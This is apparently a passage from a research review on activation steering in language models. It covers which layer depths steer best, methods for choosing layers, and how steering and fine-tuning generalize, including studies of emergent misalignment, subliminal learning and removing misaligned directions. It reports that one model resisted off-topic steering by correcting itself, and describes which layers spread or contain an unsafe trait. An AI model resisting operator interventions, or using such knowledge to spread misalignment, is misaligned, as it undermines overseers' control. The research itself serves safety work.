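After fixing the layer, Raj looked for the α that changed the behaviour most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a budget on MMLU, a set of science questions and a test of common sense. A budget of 1% means the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy must not extend below −1 percentage point on any of the three tests. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions of steering give 56 settings. Raj then measured how each chosen α affected behaviour and accuracy on new questions.

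| Budget | Settings with a usable α | Passed both checks on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3% | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5% | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1% budget, 23 of the 24 vectors still changed the behaviour on new questions, so nearly all the failures were on accuracy. Some of these may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real harm. If a vector changed whether the model was right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal gains and losses, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy would still extend to about −1.1 points, and the vector would fail despite causing no net loss.

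Raj chose the layers only for their effect on behaviour, so the budgets do not show whether steering at middle layers also does the least damage. A layer with a slightly weaker effect might be a better choice overall.

Performance also fell outside the three protected tests. With the 3% budget, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%, and rose more where the relative perturbation strength was higher (rank correlation of 0.82).

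Raj also tested the vectors on unfamiliar inputs. Sycophancy vectors built from questions about language research were tested on political questions, and vice versa. They moved answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and the effect was clear in 9 of them. When a vector had a clear effect on its own topic, a median of 46.5% of that effect remained on the other topic. Hallucination vectors had the intended effect in 7 of 8 cases on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

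Free-form answers were less predictable. Another language model rated them from 0 to 4 for how strongly they displayed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | No steering | Positive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering changed only sycophancy as intended in both directions. Under negative refusal steering, 7 of Llama 3.1's 24 answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj ran these tests only at the chosen layers, so they do not compare depths, but they show that the two-answer questions used to choose a layer may poorly predict how steering there affects ordinary text.

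### Images and output language

The best depth for steering is very different for some properties. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, a language model that also accepts pictures, in *Line of Sight*. A separate image encoder turns each picture into vectors, which enter the language model as image tokens. The researchers built steering vectors for 50 random pairs of object classes and added them at these tokens. With a "pizza" vector added, the model described a photograph of hay bales on a farm as a picnic scene.

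Steering worked best in early layers and weakened with depth. To find out why, Rajaram and colleagues set the hidden states of all image tokens to zero at one layer at a time. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but after layer 12 it hardly affected their coherence. By then the model has apparently copied the information it uses from the image tokens to the text tokens, so changing the image tokens has little effect.

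Vectors derived from the objects' names steered the image tokens no better than random vectors did. The model's representations of a picture and of the matching word were evidently not interchangeable there, which counts against the idea that a concept has one abstract representation for all kinds of input.

The evidence on controlling the language of the output is more confusing. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) steered at every layer to stop models from answering in the wrong language. They also tested leaving out one layer at a time in a 28-layer Qwen2.5 model. Leaving out layer 1 or 2 did the most harm, followed by leaving out one of layers 22 to 27. Leaving out a middle layer mattered less. Sterz and colleagues relate this to the hypothesis that middle layers do the reasoning and rely on English-centred representations.

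The design used by Sterz and colleagues differs from a normal sweep in two ways that could favour the first layers. First, it steers every layer except one, so when a middle layer is left out, its neighbours can make up for it. Second, it gives the vectors the same length at every layer. Hidden states are usually shortest in the first layers, so the relative perturbation was probably strongest there.

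*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares individual layers instead. It steers through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many. The best layers for switching the output away from the prompt's language were around 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 14 and 23 in the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. When the vector only reinforced the prompt's language, results in Llama kept improving towards the last layers, while in Gemma earlier layers did better. The best depth therefore depends on the change the operator wants, even for a single property.

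### Reading and steering peak at different layers

Bajwa and Poesio found that steering often worked best well before the layer where probes were most accurate. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in three omni-modal models, which accept text, audio and images. They built steering vectors for joy, anger and sadness at each layer and scaled them to a fixed fraction of the hidden state's length, at most 12%, so their relative strength was the same at every depth. A separate classifier rated the emotion in the generated text. To measure how well emotion could be read from the models, they trained probes on audio or images and tested them on text.

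In Qwen2.5-Omni, steering had almost no effect in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. The joy vector worked best at layer 18, where it raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.19. The table combines all three emotions, and its last column gives the correlation across layers between probe accuracy and steering effect.

| Model | Best layer for reading | Best layer for steering | Gap | Correlation |
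|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 27 (100% depth) | 20 (74%) | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 25 (81%) | 15 (48%) | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 10 (29%) | 19 (54%) | 9 | 0.36 |

Before extending the study to the second and third models, Wang and colleagues decided they would say that reading and steering diverge if the best layers for each were at least five layers apart or if the correlation between the two was below 0.30. All three models met the first criterion, and none met the second. Probe accuracy is therefore some guide to where steering works, but the single most accurate layer can be a bad choice.

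The size of the loss is uncertain. Wang and colleagues report a 26-fold difference in Qwen2.5-Omni, but this compares steering at four layers at once (+0.55) with steering at layer 27 alone (+0.02). In the same experiment, steering at layer 18 alone gave +0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but the confidence interval for the layer 18 effect just includes zero. The steering peak in MiniCPM is also doubtful, because steering that model at four layers at once had no detectable effect on joy.

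Qwen2.5-Omni is based on Qwen2.5 and also has 28 layers. The best layers for its three emotions were 17, 18 and 20. This agrees well with Raj's sweep, where the best layers for quite different behaviours were 17 to 19. The late peak therefore seems to be a property of this model family.

Zhou and colleagues found that the gap can depend on how a model was trained. They studied diffusion language models, which start from corrupted text and restore all positions over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Two of these models, MDLM and SEDD, share a 12-layer architecture and training data but have different training objectives. Zhou and colleagues steered sentiment at three neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the share of positive texts changed between the two extremes of steering.

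In MDLM, steering layers 5 to 7 moved the share by 74 percentage points and steering layers 8 to 10 moved it by 62, although probes were most accurate at layer 8. In SEDD, layers 5 to 7 gave 39 points and layers 8 to 10 gave 91, and probes were also most accurate in the later layers. Zhou and colleagues did not steer MDLM before layer 5, so its results show that the effect declines towards the output, but not necessarily that it peaks in the middle. MDLM's probe accuracy also varied by only about two points from layer 5 onward, so those layers were nearly tied for probing.

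They conclude that steering works best in the middle layers for models trained with MDLM's type of objective. The 32-layer LLaDA, a larger model of that type, fits this conclusion poorly. Steering it only at layer 26, at 84% depth, moved the share of positive texts by 67 points, the largest effect of any layer they compared.

### Has the concept formed by then?

Steering may fail in early layers because the model has not yet computed the concept. This would explain why emotion vectors had no effect in the first layers of Qwen2.5-Omni. It also fits Poulis and colleagues' finding that early "truth" directions in Llama fail on negated sentences.

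The exceptions are consistent with this explanation. In LLaVA-NeXT, the image encoder processes the picture before the language model receives it, and probes could identify the object class throughout the language model. The language of a prompt is evident from its tokens, so it is also available from the start. Operators can change both properties early.

However, this explanation only covers why steering works better towards the middle layers. Concepts mostly stay readable in later layers, so steering cannot be getting weaker there because the concepts are missing.

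### Do enough layers remain?

The decline could occur because fewer layers remain to act on the change. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for MDLM, arguing that a change at layers 5 to 7 grows as it passes through the rest of the network. But SEDD has just as many layers and responds best to late steering, so the number of remaining layers can't by itself determine where steering works best.

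Wang and colleagues combine this idea with the previous one. In their model, the effect of steering at layer ℓ is proportional to

(probe accuracy at ℓ − θ) × (number of layers after ℓ − τ)

and it is zero if either bracket is negative. The thresholds θ and τ are the minimum accuracy and the minimum number of later layers that steering needs. For Qwen2.5-Omni they found θ = 0.54 and τ = 0. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that a probe scores 0.60 at layer 14, 0.80 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 27, the last one. The predicted effects are then 0.06 × 13 = 0.78, 0.26 × 7 = 1.82 and 0.31 × 0 = 0, so steering works best at layer 20 even though the probe is more accurate at layer 27.

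With the real accuracies, the formula gives the correct layer for Qwen2.5-Omni and is one layer off for Phi-4. For MiniCPM, it predicts layer 10, but the measured peak was at layer 19. Wang and colleagues chose both thresholds separately for each model to predict a single number, so the two successes are weak evidence and the failure is more informative.

They also used the logit lens to find the layer where Qwen2.5-Omni's output word emerges. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion typically ranked in the tens of thousands among possible next tokens. At layer 23 it jumped to the top two. They infer that steering works best after the content has stabilized but before the output word is fixed.

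Steering can also work at late layers, though. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a vector at one layer at a time by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to maths problems, instead of averaging differences between examples. Vectors at most layers improved accuracy, and many recovered a large part of the gain from fine-tuning the whole model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap between the untrained and the fully trained model.

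That vector worked mainly by making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Just adding "To" to the end of each prompt achieved about three quarters of the gain. At the last layer, a vector can only make certain words more or less likely, because no later layer will process it.

These results suggest that steering is weaker at late layers partly because of how researchers build the vectors. Averaging finds a direction in which the examples differ, but the remaining computation may not respond to it, whereas training searches for a direction that works. However, a late-layer vector may work by favouring particular words, and that effect would not carry over to other languages.

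Leaving more layers after the intervention could also work against the operator by giving the model more opportunity to correct the change. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) pushed models off topic by activating unrelated features, such as body positions during a question about probability. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. Four smaller models did this less than 1% of the time.

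The steering depths are consistent with the idea that steering earlier causes more resistance. McKenzie and colleagues steered the 70-billion-parameter model at layer 33 of 80, which left about 47 layers to process the change, while the smaller models had about 10 to 24 layers left. However, the models also differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot show that steering earlier is the cause.

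Some of the correction does not depend on the remaining layers. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that began off topic, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. A model can therefore detect a problem from its own earlier words, wherever in the network the steering took place. This does not explain all of the correction, because the steered model stayed on topic better after correcting itself than it would have if it had only been given an on-topic opening.

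### Relative strength or compression?

In any sweep that uses a fixed α, differences in relative strength between layers can create or move a peak. They don't fully explain the pattern, because steering also peaked in the middle layers or somewhat later when Wang and colleagues held relative strength constant, and Raj's comparison between behaviours gave a similar result.

Compression matches the results of the layer sweeps less well. Raj's best steering layers in Qwen2.5-7B are at 63% to 70% depth. That is far from the point of greatest compression that Eliasof measured, at about 11% depth, and close to where answers can be read out most accurately, at about 74%.

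The valley in Llama 3 8B covers most of the network, so it cannot explain why the best layers for steering in the closely related Llama 3.1 all fall between 12 and 16. The rise in intrinsic dimension, at roughly layers 7 to 20 of Llama 3 8B, matches those layers somewhat better, though it is also much wider than the steering peak. If either is relevant, the rise in intrinsic dimension is more likely.

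All of this evidence is correlational. A more direct test would remove the massive activation, which would also remove the valley, and then repeat the layer sweep. If the same layers still worked best, the valley could not be the reason they work. A shift would be less conclusive, because removing the activation also affects attention.

### What layer-selection methods measure

Testing every layer is slow, so several researchers have tried to predict the best layer from the examples used to build the steering vector. The recent methods rely on properties other than compression, which would be an obvious signal to use if it made a layer good for steering.

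LayerNavigator, a 2025 method, adds together two scores. One measures how well the positive and negative examples separate along the steering vector, and the other measures how closely the differences between paired examples point in the same direction.

Nguyen and colleagues propose TopoSteer, which scores how widely those differences spread. They put all coordinates on a common scale, treat each pair's difference as a point, and connect the points using straight lines between them with the smallest total length, which is the score. For differences of (1, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the lines have lengths 2 and 4, so the score is 6. Adding the same vector to all three points doesn't change the score. TopoSteer therefore favours layers where the differences vary from pair to pair, which is closer to the opposite of compression.

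This is a surprising property to look for, because the more the differences vary, the less well their average represents each one. The results are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues steered five models towards or away from six traits, such as conscientiousness, and measured the probability of the intended answer. Steering at a single layer gave these results, averaged over the five models.

| How the layer was chosen | Probability of the intended answer |
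|---|---|
| No steering | 75.3% |
| At random | 76.6% |
| LayerNavigator | 77.7% |
| TopoSteer | 78.0% |
| TopoSteer, directions only | 79.2% |

The last version does not use the lengths of the differences, even though Nguyen and colleagues justify their method by arguing that those lengths matter. Across the five models, with one, two or three layers steered, this version beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons and lost in 4, while the main version won 7 and lost 7.

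Nearly all of the directions-only version's average lead over LayerNavigator came from one model, Qwen2.5-3B. For conscientiousness, the directions-only version chose that model's last three layers, 33 to 35, and reached 85%, while LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and reached 52%. A rule that always picked the middle layers would have missed the last three.

Choosing layers by directly measuring the effect of steering worked even better. W2S-Multi, which tries candidate layers on labelled examples and learns to choose layers for each new prompt, averaged 81.3% across the different numbers of steered layers, compared with 78.9% for TopoSteer. It took 16 minutes instead of 8.

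*Multilingual Steering by Design* comes closest to using compression as a signal for choosing layers. It proposes that a good layer for changing the output language needs enough structure shared across languages for the model to still write fluently, and enough separation to tell the languages apart. The method measures shared structure as the fraction of variation among 21 languages' steering vectors that lies along a single direction. Separability is 1 minus that fraction, and the method picks layers where both are about 50%.

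The share along one direction is the same kind of quantity as the first direction's share in matrix-based entropy, but calculated over languages instead of tokens. The rule picks layers where this share is middling rather than highest, and it correctly identified the best layers in both models tested, around layer 15 in Llama and at layers 14 and 23 in Gemma, so more compression is not always better. Steering consistently failed where separability was close to zero, as in one public set of sparse-autoencoder features for Llama. This makes sense, because a representation that no longer distinguishes between languages has no direction to steer along.

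## Does the depth of a change decide how far it generalizes?

A layer sweep measures how strongly a behaviour responds to steering at each depth. The argument for middle layers also depends on how much of that response carries over to unfamiliar inputs, which can be little even at a layer where the response is strong.

Suppose an operator builds a refusal vector from English prompts, for a model that refuses 10% of harmful requests in both English and Swahili. Steering with the same α at two different layers gives these invented refusal rates:

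| Layer | English | Swahili | Share of the English gain that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| 25 | 40% | 30% | 67% |

Layer 14 has the stronger effect in both languages, but the operator can raise α at layer 25. If two thirds of the English gain still carried over to Swahili, Swahili refusals would reach 50% by the time English refusals reached 70%, ten points more than at layer 14. Raising α can strengthen a layer's effect until it damages the text, but it can't increase the share of the gain that carries over. The argument for middle layers therefore holds only if that share is larger there.

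### The generalization slope

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of ratio for both fine-tuning and steering. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow domain also behaves badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

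Mukherjee and colleagues trained five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on answers that display one trait in one domain. For the unsafe trait, they trained on either bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, then tested each model on the other domain and on cooking, cybersecurity, DIY and social advice. For sycophancy, they trained on legal or medical questions and also tested on finance, security and sports. Another language model judged whether each answer displayed the trait.

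Each training run gives one pair of rates, the share of answers with the trait inside the training domain and the share outside it. Across many runs, the pairs lie close to a line after a change of scale:

Φ⁻¹(outside rate) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(inside rate)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into the point on a standard normal distribution that has that share of the distribution below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The generalization slope is b, and the intercept is a. If a is 0 and b is 1, the trait is as common outside the training domain as inside it.

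When training changed all layers, one line fitted all five models well for most pairs of domains. For medical to DIY advice, it explained 97% of the variation. Learning rate, weight decay and the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so a setting that reduced unsafe answers about DIY also reduced them about medicine. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the slope changed by at most 0.13 with a different weight decay or with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

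The line also roughly predicts unsafe rates for new models. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it on four models and predicted the fifth model's rates with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. In 7 of 50 such tests, the prediction was worse than using the fifth model's own average.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a more hopeful result about training length. Stopping early avoided emergent misalignment in 71% of cases and kept 93% of task performance on average. Both findings could hold where misalignment is rare. If a run on a line with a slope of 0.63 has reached 98% inside and 5% outside, its outside rate would have been about 2% when its inside rate was 91%. An evaluation with few questions could miss a rate that low.

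### Training three layers at a time

Mukherjee and colleagues then trained only three consecutive layers and froze the rest. For medical to DIY advice, the slope was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. For the unsafe trait, the slope was lower with the last three layers in 48 of the 50 combinations of a model and a pair of domains.

The next table converts these two slopes into rates. The intercepts are illustrative and assume that the untrained model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time in both domains, so a = −0.76 for the first layers and a = −1.29 for the last. For example, at an inside rate of 80%, the first layers give −0.76 + 0.63 × 0.84 = −0.23, which corresponds to an outside rate of 41%.

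| Unsafe medical answers | Unsafe DIY answers, first three layers trained | Unsafe DIY answers, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 22% | 10% |
| 80% | 41% | 16% |
| 95% | 61% | 25% |

A lower slope does not guarantee a lower outside rate, because the outside rate also depends on the intercept, a. If a were −0.76 for both, the lines would cross at an inside rate of 50%. At an inside rate of 20%, training the last layers would then give more unsafe DIY answers (14%) than training the first layers (10%).

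Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared actual rates, pairing runs on the first and last layers whose inside rates differed by no more than 2 points. Across 1,450 comparisons, the last layers had the lower outside rate 63% of the time, and the median difference was only 2 points. In the 376 comparisons where both inside rates were at least 50%, the last layers were lower 94% of the time, by a median of 28 points. Training only the last layers thus limits the spread of a trait mainly once the model has learned it well.

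The result does not depend much on the judge. GPT-4o with a stricter rubric counted 4.3% of a large shared set of answers as unsafe, compared with 25.4% for the other judge, but the slope was still higher for the first layers.

This is strong evidence that the depth of a weight change can affect how far a trait spreads. But the slope generally fell from the first layers to the last rather than peaking in the middle, so the evidence doesn't favor the middle layers. When OLMo-3-7B was trained on medical data and tested on extreme sports, the slope was 1.15 for the first three layers, 0.82 for all layers together and 0.69 for the last three. An operator would therefore start with the early layers to spread a trait and choose the late ones to contain it.

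How far a change spreads also depends on the trait. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained, with outside rates about equal to inside rates. They did not train a safe trait such as refusing harmful requests, so applying the unsafe result to one is an inference. The nearest evidence comes from a harmless skill. They trained the larger Qwen2.5 model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and other languages, and the slope again fell almost steadily with depth. Because the two traits and one skill produced two different patterns, refusal could follow either.

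### Steering one layer at a time

For the steering experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used a Qwen2.5-14B model that they had trained on bad medical advice. They built a steering vector for each layer from the model's bad and good medical answers, using the usual difference of averages. They added each vector to the original model at seven strengths and measured unsafe answers in medicine and four other domains. Fitting a line across the seven strengths gives a slope for each layer.

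Steering at middle layers produced by far the most unsafe answers, both inside and outside the medical domain. But the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, whereas it had declined almost steadily when different layers of the same model were trained on the same trait.

This comes close to a fair test of the argument for middle layers, because the slope measures how outside rates change with inside rates, not how strong the steering is. Steering had a stronger effect at middle layers but showed no advantage in generalization there. The test has low power, though, because steering at early and late layers produced few unsafe answers at any strength, leaving too little variation to estimate the slopes precisely. It could have missed a moderate advantage for middle layers, and it covers only one model and one unsafe trait.

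Mukherjee and colleagues leave open why depth affects how far training generalizes but not how far steering does. Training the last layers may mostly teach a model to prefer certain words in certain contexts, which would tie the behaviour to the vocabulary of the training domain. The last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained is an extreme case, because it worked largely by favouring the word "To". A steering vector added at every token is not tied to a domain in this way, whatever its depth.

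### When the best depth depends on the shift

Earlier work on image classifiers suggests that no single depth is best for every shift. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a large data set, then adapted them to shifted data with a few labelled examples. They changed one block of layers at a time, which they call surgical fine-tuning. On every data set, changing the best single block worked better than changing the whole network.

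The best block depended on the type of shift. The first block was best for corrupted images, where the input changes. A middle block was best for a shift in the features, where the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of members, such as different vegetables. The last layer was best when the relation between features and labels changed.

Suppose a new camera halves every brightness value. Doubling the first-layer weights on those values restores the old hidden states exactly, so the later layers need no change. If someone instead swaps the two labels of a yes-or-no classifier, reversing the sign of the last layer's weights corrects the outputs, and the earlier layers can stay as they were.

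Lee and colleagues also tested a vision transformer on two natural shifts, one in medical images from hospitals with different lighting and the other in satellite photographs from different regions and years. The table shows accuracy on the shifted data.

| Part of the network trained | Medical images | Satellite photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| All | 92.3% | 38.9% |
| Embedding layer, before the first block | 95.6% | 36.0% |
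| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

Choosing the wrong depth can eliminate most of the gain. Training the last three blocks was the best choice for the satellite photographs but added only about one point for the medical images.

Lee and colleagues trained and tested on the same shifted data, so their results show where to adapt a network to a known shift, but not how far a change made on familiar data generalizes. For steering, the results suggest only indirectly that even if a middle-layer vector still works when the user changes language, it may fail under a different kind of shift.

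Later work on language models partly fits this pattern. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) reports on a model tuned for Arabic medical questions. Tuning only its upper layers gave poor results, sometimes worse than no training, and the best range overall was layers 1 to 34. A new language is mainly a shift in the input, so early layers should matter, but such a wide range gives little evidence about which of those layers matter most.

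### Broad misalignment from a few components

Mukherjee and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) made a model broadly misaligned with a very small change, a rank-one LoRA update at a single middle layer. Such an update can add only one direction to the hidden state. Steering also caused the most misalignment at that depth. Changing a middle layer can therefore be enough to cause broad misalignment, but these results don't show that such a change generalizes further than an equally effective change at another depth.

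Work on subliminal learning points to early layers instead. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that the trait transfers more strongly when training changes an early layer. The effect does not seem to be general. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that also accepts images. Training all the language layers passed on a preference for pandas, but training only the first one did not, and the preference fell by 2.6 percentage points.

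Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tried to reverse misalignment instead. They trained three copies of a 36-layer Qwen2.5 model on bad medical, financial or sports advice. In each copy, they looked for the attention heads that moved the hidden state at layer 23 furthest in a misaligned direction. The top five were all in layers 17 to 22, and three of them were the same in every copy. They then replaced the output of those five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

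| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Random heads in the same layers had almost no effect (last column), so depth alone explains little here. The search covered only the layers before layer 23, so it could not have found important heads in later layers. Each rate comes from 144 answers to nine prompts.

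Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, compared two depths. They used a sparse autoencoder to find 20 features at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could cause misalignment when strengthened and reduce it when weakened. They then trained the model on bad financial advice, with a penalty for moving those features in the misaligned direction. With the layers above 20 frozen, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 38% to 3%, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. The penalty therefore lowered the ratio of misaligned answers outside finance to bad advice within it, which ordinary training settings had mostly failed to do.

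The same procedure worked much less well at the last layer, 32. The difference is striking because a penalty at the last layer can influence the training of every earlier layer. However, the autoencoder for layer 32 came from a different version of the model, which may have weakened the method there. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also report no comparison with an early layer. They chose a middle layer partly because of earlier work, including that of Skean and colleagues.

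With longer training, the misalignment returned, rising back to about 32% in one model. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced the layer-20 state of each generated token with the original model's state, the misalignment disappeared. They had left the later layers unchanged, so those layers evidently could not produce it by themselves. This fits the idea that the model has formed the relevant concept by layer 20, but the model had also learned to represent that concept through features the penalty did not cover.

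Some reported reversals may have simpler causes. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models to be misaligned and then aligned again. Much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for the length of the responses in the training data.

### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning controls generalization by choosing what a model may use while it learns. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, first look for directions in the hidden states that represent an unwanted concept. They compare the model's states before and after ordinary fine-tuning, or use a sparse autoencoder, and interpret the directions by reading texts that activate them. They then train the model again while removing those directions at selected layers.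 *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) writes the step as

new h = h − Q · Qᵀ · h

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the unwanted direction is (1, 0), a hidden state of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The model can't use the removed part while it trains, and after training it runs normally with nothing removed.

Casademunt and colleagues tested concept ablation on tasks where a shortcut gave the right answer in all of the training data. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted the grammar of a sentence, but in training, gender stereotypes about professions always pointed to the same pronoun. On test sentences where the stereotype pointed to the wrong pronoun, a model trained in the ordinary way followed the stereotype. Across this task and similar ones, concept ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases. It failed in a task where they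 could not separate the directions for two related grammatical concepts.

The bottleneck objective would have kept the stereotype, like the shortcut in the earlier example. Concept ablation works because someone identifies the shortcut and removes it.

The method also reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code by a factor of 18 in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and by a factor of 6 in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Removing a direction changes both the hidden states and the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights. When Casademunt and colleagues separated the two effects, changing the hidden states was enough in one model, but blocking the gradients mattered more in the other. Zero has no special meaning in the residual stream, so setting a component to zero can itself steer the model towards or away from misalignment.

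Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a set of directions at layers 18, 24 and 30 of a 48-layer Qwen2.5 model (38%, 50% and 63% depth). Nadaf found these directions before any harmful training by having the model process the same answers as if a reckless or a cautious speaker had written them. Removing them throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions at the same layers left it at 27.5%.

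However, the model also stopped giving bad advice in the training domain, so this is not evidence of a better ratio between effects inside and outside that domain. Removing the same directions from a model that had already become misaligned eliminated only about a third of its misalignment, so a layer that works well for an intervention during training may work less well for steering afterwards.

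Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, intervene throughout the network instead of choosing a depth. They fine-tune the model once as usual and find the main direction of change in each weight matrix. They then discard that model and train again, removing these directions from the gradients. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, misaligned answers fell from 4.0% to zero. The model wrote insecure code in 92.3% of test cases, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training. The best earlier result they list for concept ablation was 0.5% misaligned answers and 84.8% insecure code.

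Nadaf also tried removing directions from the gradients, but misalignment stayed at 26.6%. Nadaf took those directions from the hidden states, whereas Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took theirs from the weight changes that had made the model misaligned. This difference may explain the results, since Nadaf found that the hidden-state directions overlapped with the harmful weight changes about as little as random directions would. In these experiments, success depended more on finding the right directions than on intervening at a particular depth.

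## How steering holds up on new inputs and against prompting

Layer sweeps measure an average effect, usually on prompts similar to those used to build the steering vector. An operator who has found the best layer still doesn't know how often the vector will fail on individual inputs, or whether adding a sentence to the prompt would work better.

### Reversed effects

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of steering on individual inputs as well as on average. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. Most sets covered a belief or personality trait, such as narcissism or an interest in science, while others covered behaviours more directly relevant to safety, such as sycophancy and power-seeking. They steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat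 model at layer 13 of 32 (41% depth) and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 chat model at layer 21 of 40 (53%), because these layers had worked best for most sets in a sweep.

For each question, they took the model's score for the answer that displays the behaviour and subtracted its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven values of α from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results, whose slope is the steerability. The table shows two invented questions at three values of α.

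| | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The vector moves the model the wrong way on question 2, although the average looks good. In the real data, steerability varied widely within every set and was negative for some questions, including almost half of the questions in several sets.

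Choosing the wrong layer was not the main cause of the failures. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer sweep on the ten worst sets in each model, the same layer remained best for almost all of them. They steered one layer at a time, so a combination of layers might still do better.

The answer format caused part of the variation between questions. Tan and colleagues balanced the training questions so that the behaviour matched answer A in half of them and answer B in the other half, and they balanced "Yes" and "No" in the same way. The vectors still worked much better for one letter or word than for the other, and the favoured one differed between sets. Balancing the data stops a vector from just representing "A", but later layers may still respond to the vector more strongly when the answer that matches the behaviour is A. This bias explained much of the variation in some sets but left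 most of it unexplained in others.

Tan and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompts that told the model to have or lack the trait, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." In some tests, they built the vector from prompts without such a sentence and tested it on prompts with one. In others, they built the vector from prompts that told the model to show the trait and tested it on prompts in which the user asked for the opposite, or vice versa.

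Sets that steered well on familiar prompts mostly steered well on changed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. A vector that works in testing is therefore reasonably likely to work under this kind of shift. But the average effect was smaller on changed prompts, especially in Qwen, and a few vectors lost most of their effect.

Tan and colleagues measured the loss by dividing the vector's steerability on the new prompts by that of a vector built on those prompts. A ratio of 0.5 means the old vector works half as well as one built for the new prompts. The ratio tended to be higher when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under the old and new prompts, though the relationship was weak. This is awkward for safety, because an operator usually steers to get behaviour the model would not otherwise show.

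All these tests used the same layer in each model, so they can't show whether a vector from another depth would have lost less. Mukherjee and colleagues' generalization slopes for individual layers come closer to that comparison and showed no consistent advantage for the middle layers.

### Why some behaviours steer more reliably

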